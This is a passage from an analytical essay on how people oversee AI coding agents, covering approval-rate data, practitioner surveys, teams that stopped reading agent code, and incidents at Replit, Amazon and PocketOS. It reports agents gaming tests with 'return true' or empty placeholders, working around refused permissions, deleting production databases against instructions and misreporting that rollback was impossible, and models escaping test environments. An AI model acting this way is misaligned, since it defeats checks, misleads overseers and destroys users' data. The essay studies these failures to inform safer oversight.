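Users do, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. A plan might say that the agent will treat a monthly renewal as a new purchase, which an engineer at the payments company can judge from what she knows about season tickets. A permission request often shows a command whose effects are harder to see. The contrast suggests that people pay more attention to decisions they can understand and want to influence. The rejection rate doesn't show that users reject the right plans, because they may sometimes reject a plan only because they changed their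 minds about what they wanted.

The 97% also leaves out the people who rely on the agent most. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests, and about half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance. These automatic approvals don't count as answers to a request.

Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose otherwise. Future usage records will be weaker evidence of trust, because users who keep a default setting may never have thought about it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It had earlier reported that an older version of the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went too far, and conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards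 for anyone who carefully read every request.

### How much AI companies still steer

The companies that build these models also use them heavily. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its October filing to go public, said Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The filing describes engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work, but it doesn't define a contribution or give the share of code that goes into use without human changes.

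The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 50% in the autumn of 2025, and that human developers then review it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

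The 90% measures how much agents write, while DeepMind's 88% measures how often people steer them. If an engineer tells an agent three times to correct a refund rule and types no code herself, the agent has written the whole change and she has steered it. DeepMind's figure is more useful for judging whether people are still involved. It implies that about one change in eight needed no steering, but it doesn't show whether those changes were spelling corrections or important parts of a system. "Steering" could also mean anything from one sentence of advice to a day's work.

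Anthropic similarly says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

These numbers measure how much the companies rely on agents, but not whether they are right to. Success rates can help show that. Anthropic reported that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 from August to December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If the success rate had fallen, fewer interventions would have looked like neglect. Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, so the result depends on how well it judges its own work.

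### How practitioners describe their decisions

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents. They then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. All the participants volunteered, many through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

Nearly half of those 107 (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But when asked in another question about permissions in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention. So at least 24 people said they paid close attention but did not say they read requests carefully. They may have meant something sensible, such as checking which file a request names. Still, the share who appeared attentive differed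 by more than 20 percentage points depending on how the question was worded.

Most respondents said they adjust their attention to the risk. About three quarters look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% would never give an agent administrator access. Many also supervise in ways an approval rate doesn't measure. Salerno and colleagues cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it live and reviewing the result. In the new survey, 50.5% set limits in advance, 69.2% interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52.3% check at the end, and 40.2% let the agent run with little monitoring.

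An engineer who confines an agent to a copy of the payment program, with no access to real cards, can reasonably approve its requests without reading them, but doing so on the live program would be dangerous. People who are short of time can also skip the reading without weighing that risk. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something recalled deciding, "I'm not going to read anything".

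Refusing a request doesn't always make clear what the agent may not do, either. Another interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by other means. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. For example, an engineer might refuse to let an agent read a file of customer passwords, meaning that it should not touch any passwords, while the agent applies the refusal only to that file.

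Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, which is their most important conclusion for vendors. Some researchers have proposed systems that learn from a user's past decisions and make similar ones automatically. If an engineer clicks "allow" 200 times on a Friday evening because she is tired and wants to go home, such a system could approve similar requests on Monday as if she had chosen that policy deliberately.

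People who review changes submitted by others put more emphasis on who takes responsibility for the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Respondents' willingness to review a pull request depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. They did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a pull request.

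Rahman and colleagues distinguish how easy a change is to review from whether it is correct. A correct change to the refund rules can be hard to review if nobody explains why it is needed, while pointing out the uncertain part can make a flawed change easy to review. Without such explanations, the reviewer has to do work that the contributor skipped. Many projects now have rules to prevent this. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those 118 projects, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. Most of these maintainers accept agents' code but still want a person to be accountable for it.

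### What the surveys measure

In a November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review their own code. The survey had 377 respondents, who worked in the United States and Europe, and 325 of them finished the questionnaire. Kerner reports that 82% also said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. A person can review code after an agent has, so the 47% is not an estimate of how many companies have removed people.

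The manual review is often shallow. 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Many of the other 74% may be fairly confident, and people also overestimate how well they understand a colleague's code. Even so, this self-assessment is a poor result for a process that is supposed to keep people informed about their software.

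The survey also asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Almost half (48%) named the person who requested the change, 14% named the person who approved it, and 38% gave neither answer. It isn't obvious who the approver would be when machines do both the review and the merge. After a failure, a company's engineers could easily disagree about which of them has to explain it.

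CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and 45% of respondents named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A month earlier, the research firm Coleman Parkes had published a survey for Undo, whose product uses AI to find the causes of software failures. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck in that survey was debugging, understanding and maintaining code. In both surveys, the main bottleneck was close to the problem the sponsor's product addresses. Both results could be right, since the surveys may have reached different kinds of team, but a sponsor influences which problems a questionnaire asks about.

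Larger, older surveys measured trust more directly. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% in 2024. Over the same year, the share who trusted the accuracy of the tools' output fell from 43% to 33%, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. About 90% used AI at work, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated, so at least 20% must have been in both groups.

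### Why people rely on agents they distrust

Many people rely on agents they have doubts about. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners who all had experience with agents, and 62.6% said they sometimes doubt that an agent is doing what it claims. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the product.

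It can be reasonable to use an agent you don't trust, because the decision depends on how much harm an error would do and how easily someone could undo it, as well as on how often the agent is wrong. An engineer who expects one in five of an agent's drafts to be bad may still save time by asking for them, provided she can recognise the bad ones. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. Employers and deadlines also leave some people little choice. People may therefore use agents heavily without trusting them, and may say they distrust agents without checking their work.

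How much people say they trust agents is also weak evidence of whether agents are trustworthy. Stack Overflow's respondents became less trusting during a year in which the models improved considerably, perhaps because they had seen more errors by then or were using the tools for harder work. Judged by stated trust alone, the tools would have seemed to be getting worse.

Distrust can make software more reliable. Suppose two teams use the same agent on similar payment programs. One team distrusts the agent, reads each change closely and releases three faults per 1,000 changes. The other trusts it, reads little and releases eight. Since the agent is the same, the difference comes from the teams' habits.

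People's accounts of their own work are also unreliable. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which AI tools slowed down experienced developers who believed they had become more productive. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which reviewers examined AI-written code differently from how they said they would. Someone's good experience with an agent is some evidence that it is reliable, but a few hundred changes without a problem can't rule out rare failures, and the person may have missed some problems.

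Organisations could replace such impressions with records, but only 22% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said theirs tracks the defects that reach customers, while 30% said it tracks how much AI output it is paying for. CodeRabbit tracks defects, and its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes go out without human review. If engineers release risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews their work until their record improves.

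## Teams that stopped reading the code

Some teams have gone further than CodeRabbit and stopped, or nearly stopped, reading their agents' code. In premise 3 of their argument, the critics claim that nothing can replace human readers. One well-documented success would refute that claim, at least for that kind of software. These teams explain their methods in detail, but few publish how often their software fails.

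### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who may use a company's systems. In July 2025 Justin McCarthy, its chief technology officer at the time, formed an AI team with two colleagues. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives the team's two rules, which are that people must not write code and must not review it. The production process works as follows:

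1. People write a specification and a set of scenarios, each of which describes something a user wants to do from beginning to end.
2. Agents write the program and run it against copies of the outside services it depends on.
3. Simulated users work through the scenarios many times.
4. A language model judges how many of those runs would probably satisfy a real user.
5. The agents revise the program until the results are good enough, and nobody reads the code.

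Before the team used scenarios, it worked without tests and did not get very far. It then added tests, and the agents began to take shortcuts. One was to write "return true", which makes a function output "true" for any input. In the payment program, such a function would approve every refund and pass any test that only tried valid refunds. The team also stored the tests with the code, so an agent could rewrite a test to match a faulty program.

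McCarthy's team therefore often kept its scenarios outside the codebase. It also stopped asking whether every test had passed, because much of its software contains agents that may behave differently each time. Instead, it measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

An average like this can hide a serious fault. If the payments company ran 200 scenarios 50 times each and 9,950 of the 10,000 runs went well, satisfaction would be 99.5%. The 50 failures might be scattered, or they might be all 50 runs of one scenario, such as a parent buying two identical tickets. The company would have to check each scenario's score to find out. The score also depends on a model's judgement, and that model may miss the same faults as the agents that wrote the code. McCarthy doesn't say what score is high enough for a release.

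The copied services include Jira, Slack, three Google products and Okta, which manages logins. With these copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, explains that agents built each copy from the service's public documentation. If the agents misread the documentation, the copy and the program might both contain the mistake. But the team also required each copy to work with the popular public software libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. This provides a useful outside check, but only on the features those libraries use.

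McCarthy's benchmark is that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price. The benchmark measures only how much the agents work, so a team could meet it even if its agents kept repeating the same mistake.

The people at StrongDM still decide what the system should do, which scenarios it has to handle and which constraints matter.

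According to StrongDM's *Products* page, the factory's output includes a store for agents' conversation histories, an identity system for people and agents, and a coding agent called Attractor. Willison counted about 32,000 lines of code in the conversation store. Attractor's public repository contained no code, only three documents specifying the program for users to give to their own coding agent. Two users could therefore end up with different programs, and a fault in one might not exist in the other.

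Delinea (2026), another access-management company, agreed to buy StrongDM three weeks before McCarthy described the factory in public. It completed the purchase on 5 March (Ordman, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition*, 2026). The sale is weak evidence that the method works, because StrongDM had other products and had been in business for about a decade. Two weeks later Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced that it was combining its keys with Delinea's platform and StrongDM's identity system to prove that a verified person authorised what an agent did. At least some of these companies' customers therefore seem to want someone to answer for agents' actions.

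McCarthy now runs Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to his profile on the conference site Sched. In *Build your company's software factory*, Diffusion offers to build AI systems with a customer's own experts. His departure could test Naur's claim that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. If Delinea's staff can extend the factory's software using only the specifications and scenarios, that would count against the claim.

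McCarthy published no figures on defects or security flaws. Willison visited the team in October 2025, three months after it formed, and saw working demonstrations of its agent system, the copied services and the simulated users. His visit is independent evidence that three people could build a lot quickly this way, but nobody can tell from a demonstration how often the software fails. The critique by Stanford Law School provides no evidence of that either, because it is based on the design of the process rather than on failures.

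### A million lines with a program to copy

Paul Dix, a co-founder of the database project InfluxDB, discussed a better-documented case in August 2026. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Dix marvels that AI wrote a million lines of code and then refined them over a couple of months into reliable software that now runs on millions of developers' machines. Dix doesn't name the project in the passage, but Willison files it under Bun, a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs.

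*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The Zig version had a long history of crashes and memory leaks. In Zig, programmers have to write most of the instructions for releasing memory themselves, and they sometimes forget one or release the same memory twice. Rust handles much of this automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes.

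Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide, which he read. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning. Another copy then applied their corrections.

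These agents took shortcuts too. When Sumner asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and added long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He corrected the process instead of the code, which is what Morris means by working on the loop.

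The agents could check each new file against the original, and Bun's tests worked with either version because they were written in a third language. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running. Once they all passed on six platforms, he merged the new version on 14 May, 11 days after he started. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Rewrites by hand also tend to run late, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years.

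Sumner did read "a lot of the code", with the old and new versions side by side. But the change added 1,009,272 lines. At 150 lines an hour, the rate of IBM's inspections, he could have read only about 4% of them in the 11 days before the merge, even reading day and night. He may have read faster because he already knew the original, but it is safe to assume that nobody had read most of the new code by then.

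By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation introduced, and the team had fixed them all. In one case, a line in the old program checked for an error and also recorded a file that a web page would need when it refreshed. The line looked almost the same in Rust, but Rust runs checks of that kind only in the versions developers test with, so the released version no longer recorded the file. In another case, the agents left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. The lower limit also exposed a small counting error that the agents had copied from the original program.

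The 19 faults Sumner counted can't fairly be compared with the 1,000 to 10,000 that Hoare's estimate implies for a program of this size, because Hoare's estimate includes errors nobody has found. Sumner counted only those found in the first eight weeks, before the first stable release. He also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new one fixes. In a test that ran the same build 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one 0.6.

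Some of the evidence comes from outside Bun. Prisma, a company that hosts other people's programs, had memory leaks with the old version, and connections that did not recover after it paused a machine. It tested the Rust version for the same problems and found none. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting his own copy. Millions of people have therefore used the translated code, although Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude Code and had a reason to adopt it early.

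It is harder to tell how many of Bun's later defects came from the translation. A log of changes by kt3k (2026) records a day of memory-safety repairs three weeks after the merge. Another fault fixed that day had made Bun report that a data stream was free when another part of the program was using it. Bun (2026) released the first stable Rust version, 1.4, on 20 August, then fixed 202 issues in version 1.4.1. One was a security weakness in how programs fetch web pages, where Bun sometimes compared a site's security certificate with a name that a user could have supplied instead of the address it was contacting. In September Bun repaired two faults that 1.4.1 had introduced, one of which could make a program calculate wrong values. The logs don't trace these faults to the translation, and some may be older. A popular program under active development also gets many bug reports regardless of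 who wrote the code.

*Bun's migration from Zig to Rust as a potential case study* is more sceptical. It says the code grew from about 600,000 lines to over a million, even though Rust usually needs fewer lines than Zig for the same task, and blames Claude for the extra complexity. Sumner's own figure in July was about 780,000 lines. By either count, people now have more code to maintain. Sumner thinks the team can manage because the agents kept the original structure, so anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code. If he is right, the programmers kept their theory of Bun, in Naur's sense, through a translation they mostly did not read, though they had that theory only because people had built the original.

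Dix anticipated the objection that the agents had an "oracle", a program that could always give them the right answer, and he thought it understated the achievement. In his view, AI can produce highly complex software if people build a way to verify it and give proper direction. He is right that having the old program did not make the work trivial, but the way to verify software is often the hardest part to build, and Bun's developers had spent years on theirs. If the payments company translated its program, it could run both versions on last year's orders and investigate every difference. But if it started selling season tickets, it would have no old answers to compare with, and someone would have to decide how renewals should work.

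### OpenAI's product without hand-written code

OpenAI tried something similar without an old program to copy. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a small team began in an empty repository in late August 2025. The company's agent, Codex, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. After five months the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers did most of this, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, and a few outsiders have tested it.

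The engineers describe each task to Codex, which writes the change, reviews it and asks other agents for reviews until they all approve it. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. The engineers choose priorities, turn users' feedback into criteria that a change has to meet, and judge the results. When Codex gets stuck, they work out what tool or information it lacks and have Codex add it.

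Human testing became the bottleneck, so the team gave Codex a way to operate the product itself and read its logs. An agent can now record a video of a fault, fix the fault and record a second video showing that the fix works. The team also divided the product into layers and wrote automatic checks that reject code connecting them in forbidden ways. In the payment program, such a check could reject code that lets the ticket screen charge a card without going through the part that looks for repeated identifiers. The layers help agents by keeping the code modular, which Regehr ranked first for human programmers.

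Despite these checks, the code got worse over time because Codex copies whatever patterns it finds, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down their preferences as rules and set agents to look for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute, which is probably enough time to confirm that a repair follows the rule, but not that the rest of the program still works.

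The team also lets changes through with few required checks, because it finds that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. That may well be true of an internal product whose users can report faults to its makers. It would be a poor policy for a payments company, where a mistake may affect thousands of cards before anyone corrects it. Lopopolo warns that the results depend on this repository's tools and may not carry over to other repositories without a similar investment.

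Lopopolo writes that the product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", but doesn't say how often it breaks. He also says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. *Harness Engineering*, a response on Martin Fowler's site, argues that checks can capture only part of what experienced developers contribute, and that a good harness directs human effort where it matters most.

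### What Martin put in place of reading

Robert C. Martin's handbook taught programmers to write code that other people could read. But in a July 2026 statement quoted by Seemann, he says he can take advantage of his agents' productivity only by not reading their code. Instead, he surrounds the agents with "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests, and says he has very high confidence in the result.

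One of these constraints, mutation testing, checks the tests. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the tests again. The payment program, for example, stores an identifier for a day. If the tool shortens that to an hour and every test still passes, no test covers a phone that reconnects the next morning. Mutation testing guards against weak tests that "return true" can pass. But the tool can only change existing code, so it will not reveal that everyone forgot about identical tickets.

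By October Martin had "walked back on his harness use", according to Seemann, who gives no details. Martin may still not have been reading the code, since he could have dropped some constraints and kept the rest of his method. His statement expressed confidence but included no count of failures. Dix has changed his practice too. In February 2026, The Changelog's *Building the machine that builds the machine* reported that he had gone back to writing code by hand for a while and then returned to AI "with a lot more oversight". Views that change this fast are a weak basis for a company's long-term policy.

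### Osmani's middle position

Osmani thinks people can leave code unread but must own each decision to ship it. In *Own the Outer Loop* (Osmani, 2026), he divides the work into two loops. Agents get the inner loop, in which they investigate a task, write the code and verify it. Engineers own the outer loop, in which they look at the evidence and decide whether to ship the change, block it or send it back. Someone also has to be able to explain why the change should exist, why it is safe enough and what they will do if it goes wrong.

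*Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (Osmani, 2026) describes a "lights-on" factory, where people review code in the areas of highest risk, such as logins and payments, or where automatic checks tend to fail. Its sample instructions forbid an agent to change login code, billing or existing test conditions. The agent must also list the remaining risks and leave the merge to a person.

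Selective review could save the payments company a lot of time. Suppose its agents make 200 changes a month, 20 of them to refunds and charges. An engineer reads those 20 and a random tenth of the rest, 38 changes in total. At eight minutes each, this takes about five hours instead of 27. The random sample also gives her some evidence about the changes nobody reads. If she finds no faults in the 18 sampled changes, she can conclude from the rule of three only that the failure rate among the other changes is below about 17%. After ten such months the limit would be 1.7%, if she recognises every fault she sees and the agents stay the same.

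The method works only if people can tell in advance which changes are risky. A change to how the ticket app displays dates looks harmless, but it could alter when a season ticket renews. Random sampling can catch some of these mistakes, but it would usually miss a rare one.

Osmani's own experience also shows how ownership can become a formality. He once merged a feature that let users mark favourites, after the tests had passed and he had tried it in a browser. When he wanted to adjust it a few days later, he could not explain how it worked and had to go through it step by step. He was responsible for the change he had approved, but he did not understand it well enough to direct an agent to alter it. He lost only some time, but if a feature had charged people twice, he would have had to learn how it worked before he could answer a regulator.

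Careful checking also takes up some of the time that agents save. When Osmani's factory worked on a sample film app, a search feature with no rejections took 7 minutes, while a favourites feature with two rejections and a decision by a person took 56 minutes. The checks caught real problems, but he admits that some of the time was overhead.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who writes the specification | Who checks the code | Who can stop a release | Who answers for failures | What outcomes are public |
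|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM | People | A model that judges hidden scenarios | Not stated | Not stated | Demonstrations and some released software, no defect rates |
| Bun | The old program and its tests, plus a guide by Claude and Sumner | Tests and other agents, with some reading by Sumner | Sumner decided on the merge | Sumner reported the faults publicly | 19 known faults from the translation, memory and speed figures, later bug fixes |
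| OpenAI | Engineers, through tasks and acceptance criteria | Agents, and people if they choose | Not stated; agents often merge their own changes | Not stated | Size, speed and number of users, no defect rates |
| Martin | Not stated | Tests and quality measures that he chose | Not stated | Not stated | His own confidence |
| Osmani | People | Automatic checks, and people where the risk is high | A person | The person who owns the change | Timings from a sample app, no defect rates |

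Bun has by far the best evidence on reliability, but a person read much of its code. StrongDM followed the strictest rule against reading code but published no defect rates. These cases therefore don't show that software stays reliable when nobody reads the code, although Bun's results make it hard to argue that somebody has to read every line.

Someone at StrongDM and someone at OpenAI surely had the authority to stop a release, even though the entries are "not stated". But companies describing a process meant to replace human review should say who that person is and what evidence they see, since under Osmani's approach, deciding whether to stop a release is most of what people still do.

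All these cases are also self-selected. If 40 teams stopped reading their code and four did well, those four would be the most likely to write about it, and readers would see only successes. Most of the people reporting these cases also have something to gain. OpenAI sells Codex, and Anthropic sells the model that translated Bun. StrongDM was about to change owners when McCarthy described its factory, and he now sells the method. Their figures may still be accurate, and Sumner's detailed list of faults is more candid than most companies' accounts of their own software. But a company that reports its own results chooses what to count, and outsiders can't easily check work in a private repository such as OpenAI's. Bun's code is public, so researchers could trace its bug reports to see which bugs came from the translation.

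The people involved were also unusually experienced. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and Martin has spent decades teaching programmers how to test. They could recognise a bad shortcut from a short description and knew which checks to demand. A team that copied their tools without that experience might get worse results. Their success also leaves open how young programmers would gain such expertise if they never read code.

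These programs are also too young to show whether they will decay as Naur's compiler did. OpenAI's product was five months old when Lopopolo described it, and its engineers had already needed to automate the clean-up.

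## Incidents in which agents acted without effective human checks

The teams that stopped reading their code mostly published successes. Failures usually become public when an angry customer posts about one or an employee talks to a newspaper. Two well-documented cases, at Replit and PocketOS, became public through customers, and two at Amazon through leaks. None of the four is known to have started with a fault in code nobody had read. In three, an agent acted on a running system, and in the fourth it gave an engineer bad advice. They are therefore better evidence about people approving an agent's actions than about people reviewing its code.

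### Replit and the ignored instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and according to SFist (2025) he had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live production database.

Lemkin meant to approve the agent's actions, but this requirement was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. The agent could reach the live data without his approval, so nothing stopped it when it ignored that instruction.

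The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which doesn't help anyone prevent a repeat.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post of 20 July, reproduced by NDTV, that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this should never be possible. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, so that an agent that ignores its instructions during development can damage only a copy of the data. The company also refunded Lemkin, promised a review of what had happened, and announced better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

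### Kiro and the disputed cause

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers in one region of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows what they spend on AWS, for about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in. The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees said in the report that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would have. A senior AWS employee, quoted by The Decoder, called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

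Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said that an engineer's permissions were too broad and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Amazon called the interruption brief and said no customer had asked about it.

These accounts agree more than the dispute suggests. A person with that role could also have deleted the environment, so Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the damage. But the agent's decision still matters, because an engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a less destructive fix. Kiro requests authorisation by default, and Amazon's statement doesn't specify whether it did so this time and someone approved. Amazon's new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access", which adds the review by a second person that its employees had said was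 missing.

The Financial Times also described a second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but GeekWire noted that the newspaper had reported Amazon acknowledging one. Amazon had told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the failure was internal.

### Bad advice at Amazon's shop

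In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. The worst was a six-hour outage on 5 March, when shoppers could not check out or see prices (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon reportedly lost about 6.3 million orders that day and 120,000 on 2 March, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

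An internal Amazon document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting to discuss the document. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

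If Amazon's account is right, there was a person between the AI and the website, and that person made the mistake. Another approval would have helped only if the approver knew the wiki was out of date, and Naur thought documents could never fully contain that kind of knowledge. Amazon also conceded that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. Nobody outside the company can say how much AI contributed to the other incidents. Amazon's layoffs of about 30,000 corporate workers between October and January could also have made failures more likely or repairs slower.

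Amazon's response is also disputed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Business Insider then reported a 90-day "code safety reset", which according to NDTV covered 335 critical systems and required documentation and two reviews of each change. These accounts are compatible if the reset applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not engineers used AI.

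Such a rule would address the problem better than one limited to AI-assisted changes. Kotak Neo reports that in another of the incidents, someone released a change that had not gone through the full approval process. If no AI was involved, the narrower rule would not have covered it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was a Cursor product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned only the staging environment, a copy for rehearsing changes (AI Incident Database's *Railway API* has the outline). The deletion went through in four steps:

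1. The agent found an access token, a kind of long-lived password, stored on disk. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web addresses.
2. The token also gave full control over the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The founder, Jer Crane, quoted by The Daily WTF, wrote that Railway had given no warning of this when PocketOS created the token.
3. The agent sent a delete command straight to Railway's programming interface. On Railway's website, a deletion could be undone for 48 hours, but the interface carried it out at once.
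4. Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, so they disappeared as well.

Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that the deletion took nine seconds and seemed to have erased three months of customer data. An engineer supervising the agent would have had almost no chance of stopping it. People had better chances to prevent the loss earlier, when they designed the tokens, left one on disk and decided where to keep the backups.

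Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing on its blog, explains that the interface had always carried out any command sent with a valid token, because automatic release scripts relied on that. A programmer decides on any deletion when writing such a script, but an agent decides as it works. Railway now holds deletions made through the interface for 48 hours too.

### Another approval or fewer permissions

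| Incident | Would another human approval have prevented it? | What could have limited the damage even if nobody spotted the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, if the software had enforced it and Lemkin had refused | Separate development and production databases |
| Kiro | Perhaps, if a second engineer understood the deletion | A role without the power to delete the environment |
| Amazon's shop | Only if the approver knew the wiki was outdated | Limits on how far one change can spread |
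| PocketOS | Perhaps, if someone recognised the command | A token limited to web addresses, delayed deletion, or backups elsewhere |

People often approve dangerous requests, which strengthens the case for giving agents fewer permissions. Suppose agents at the payments company try to delete something important ten times a year. Anthropic's testers refused under 14% of dangerous commands. At that rate, an approval step would stop one or two of the ten attempts, while a token without delete permission would stop them all. If one token in 20 mistakenly allowed deletion, an average of 0.5 attempts a year would still succeed. Delaying deletions by 48 hours, with someone noticing in 19 cases out of 20, would cut that to 0.025 a year, or one lost database every 40 years on average.

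That last figure assumes the two safeguards fail independently, which was not the case at PocketOS. The broad token, the instant deletion and the backup in the same volume were all features of one provider's system. A copy held elsewhere would have been more independent. When Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets, the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company (The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024)).

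Limiting an agent's permissions can't prevent every failure. The payment program must be able to charge cards, so no access rule will stop it from charging one twice, and the company has to rely on tests, refunds and a quick way to withdraw the release. A capable agent may also find a way around a barrier. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), several AI laboratories disclosed in July and August 2026 that models had got out of test environments, in some cases through an unintended opening such as a configuration error.

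People also have to set the permissions, and at AWS and PocketOS they got them wrong. But an engineer can spend an afternoon writing an access rule and ask a colleague to look for flaws in it, while they may have only a few seconds to review each of the 50 requests that arrive later.

### Outages that needed no AI agent

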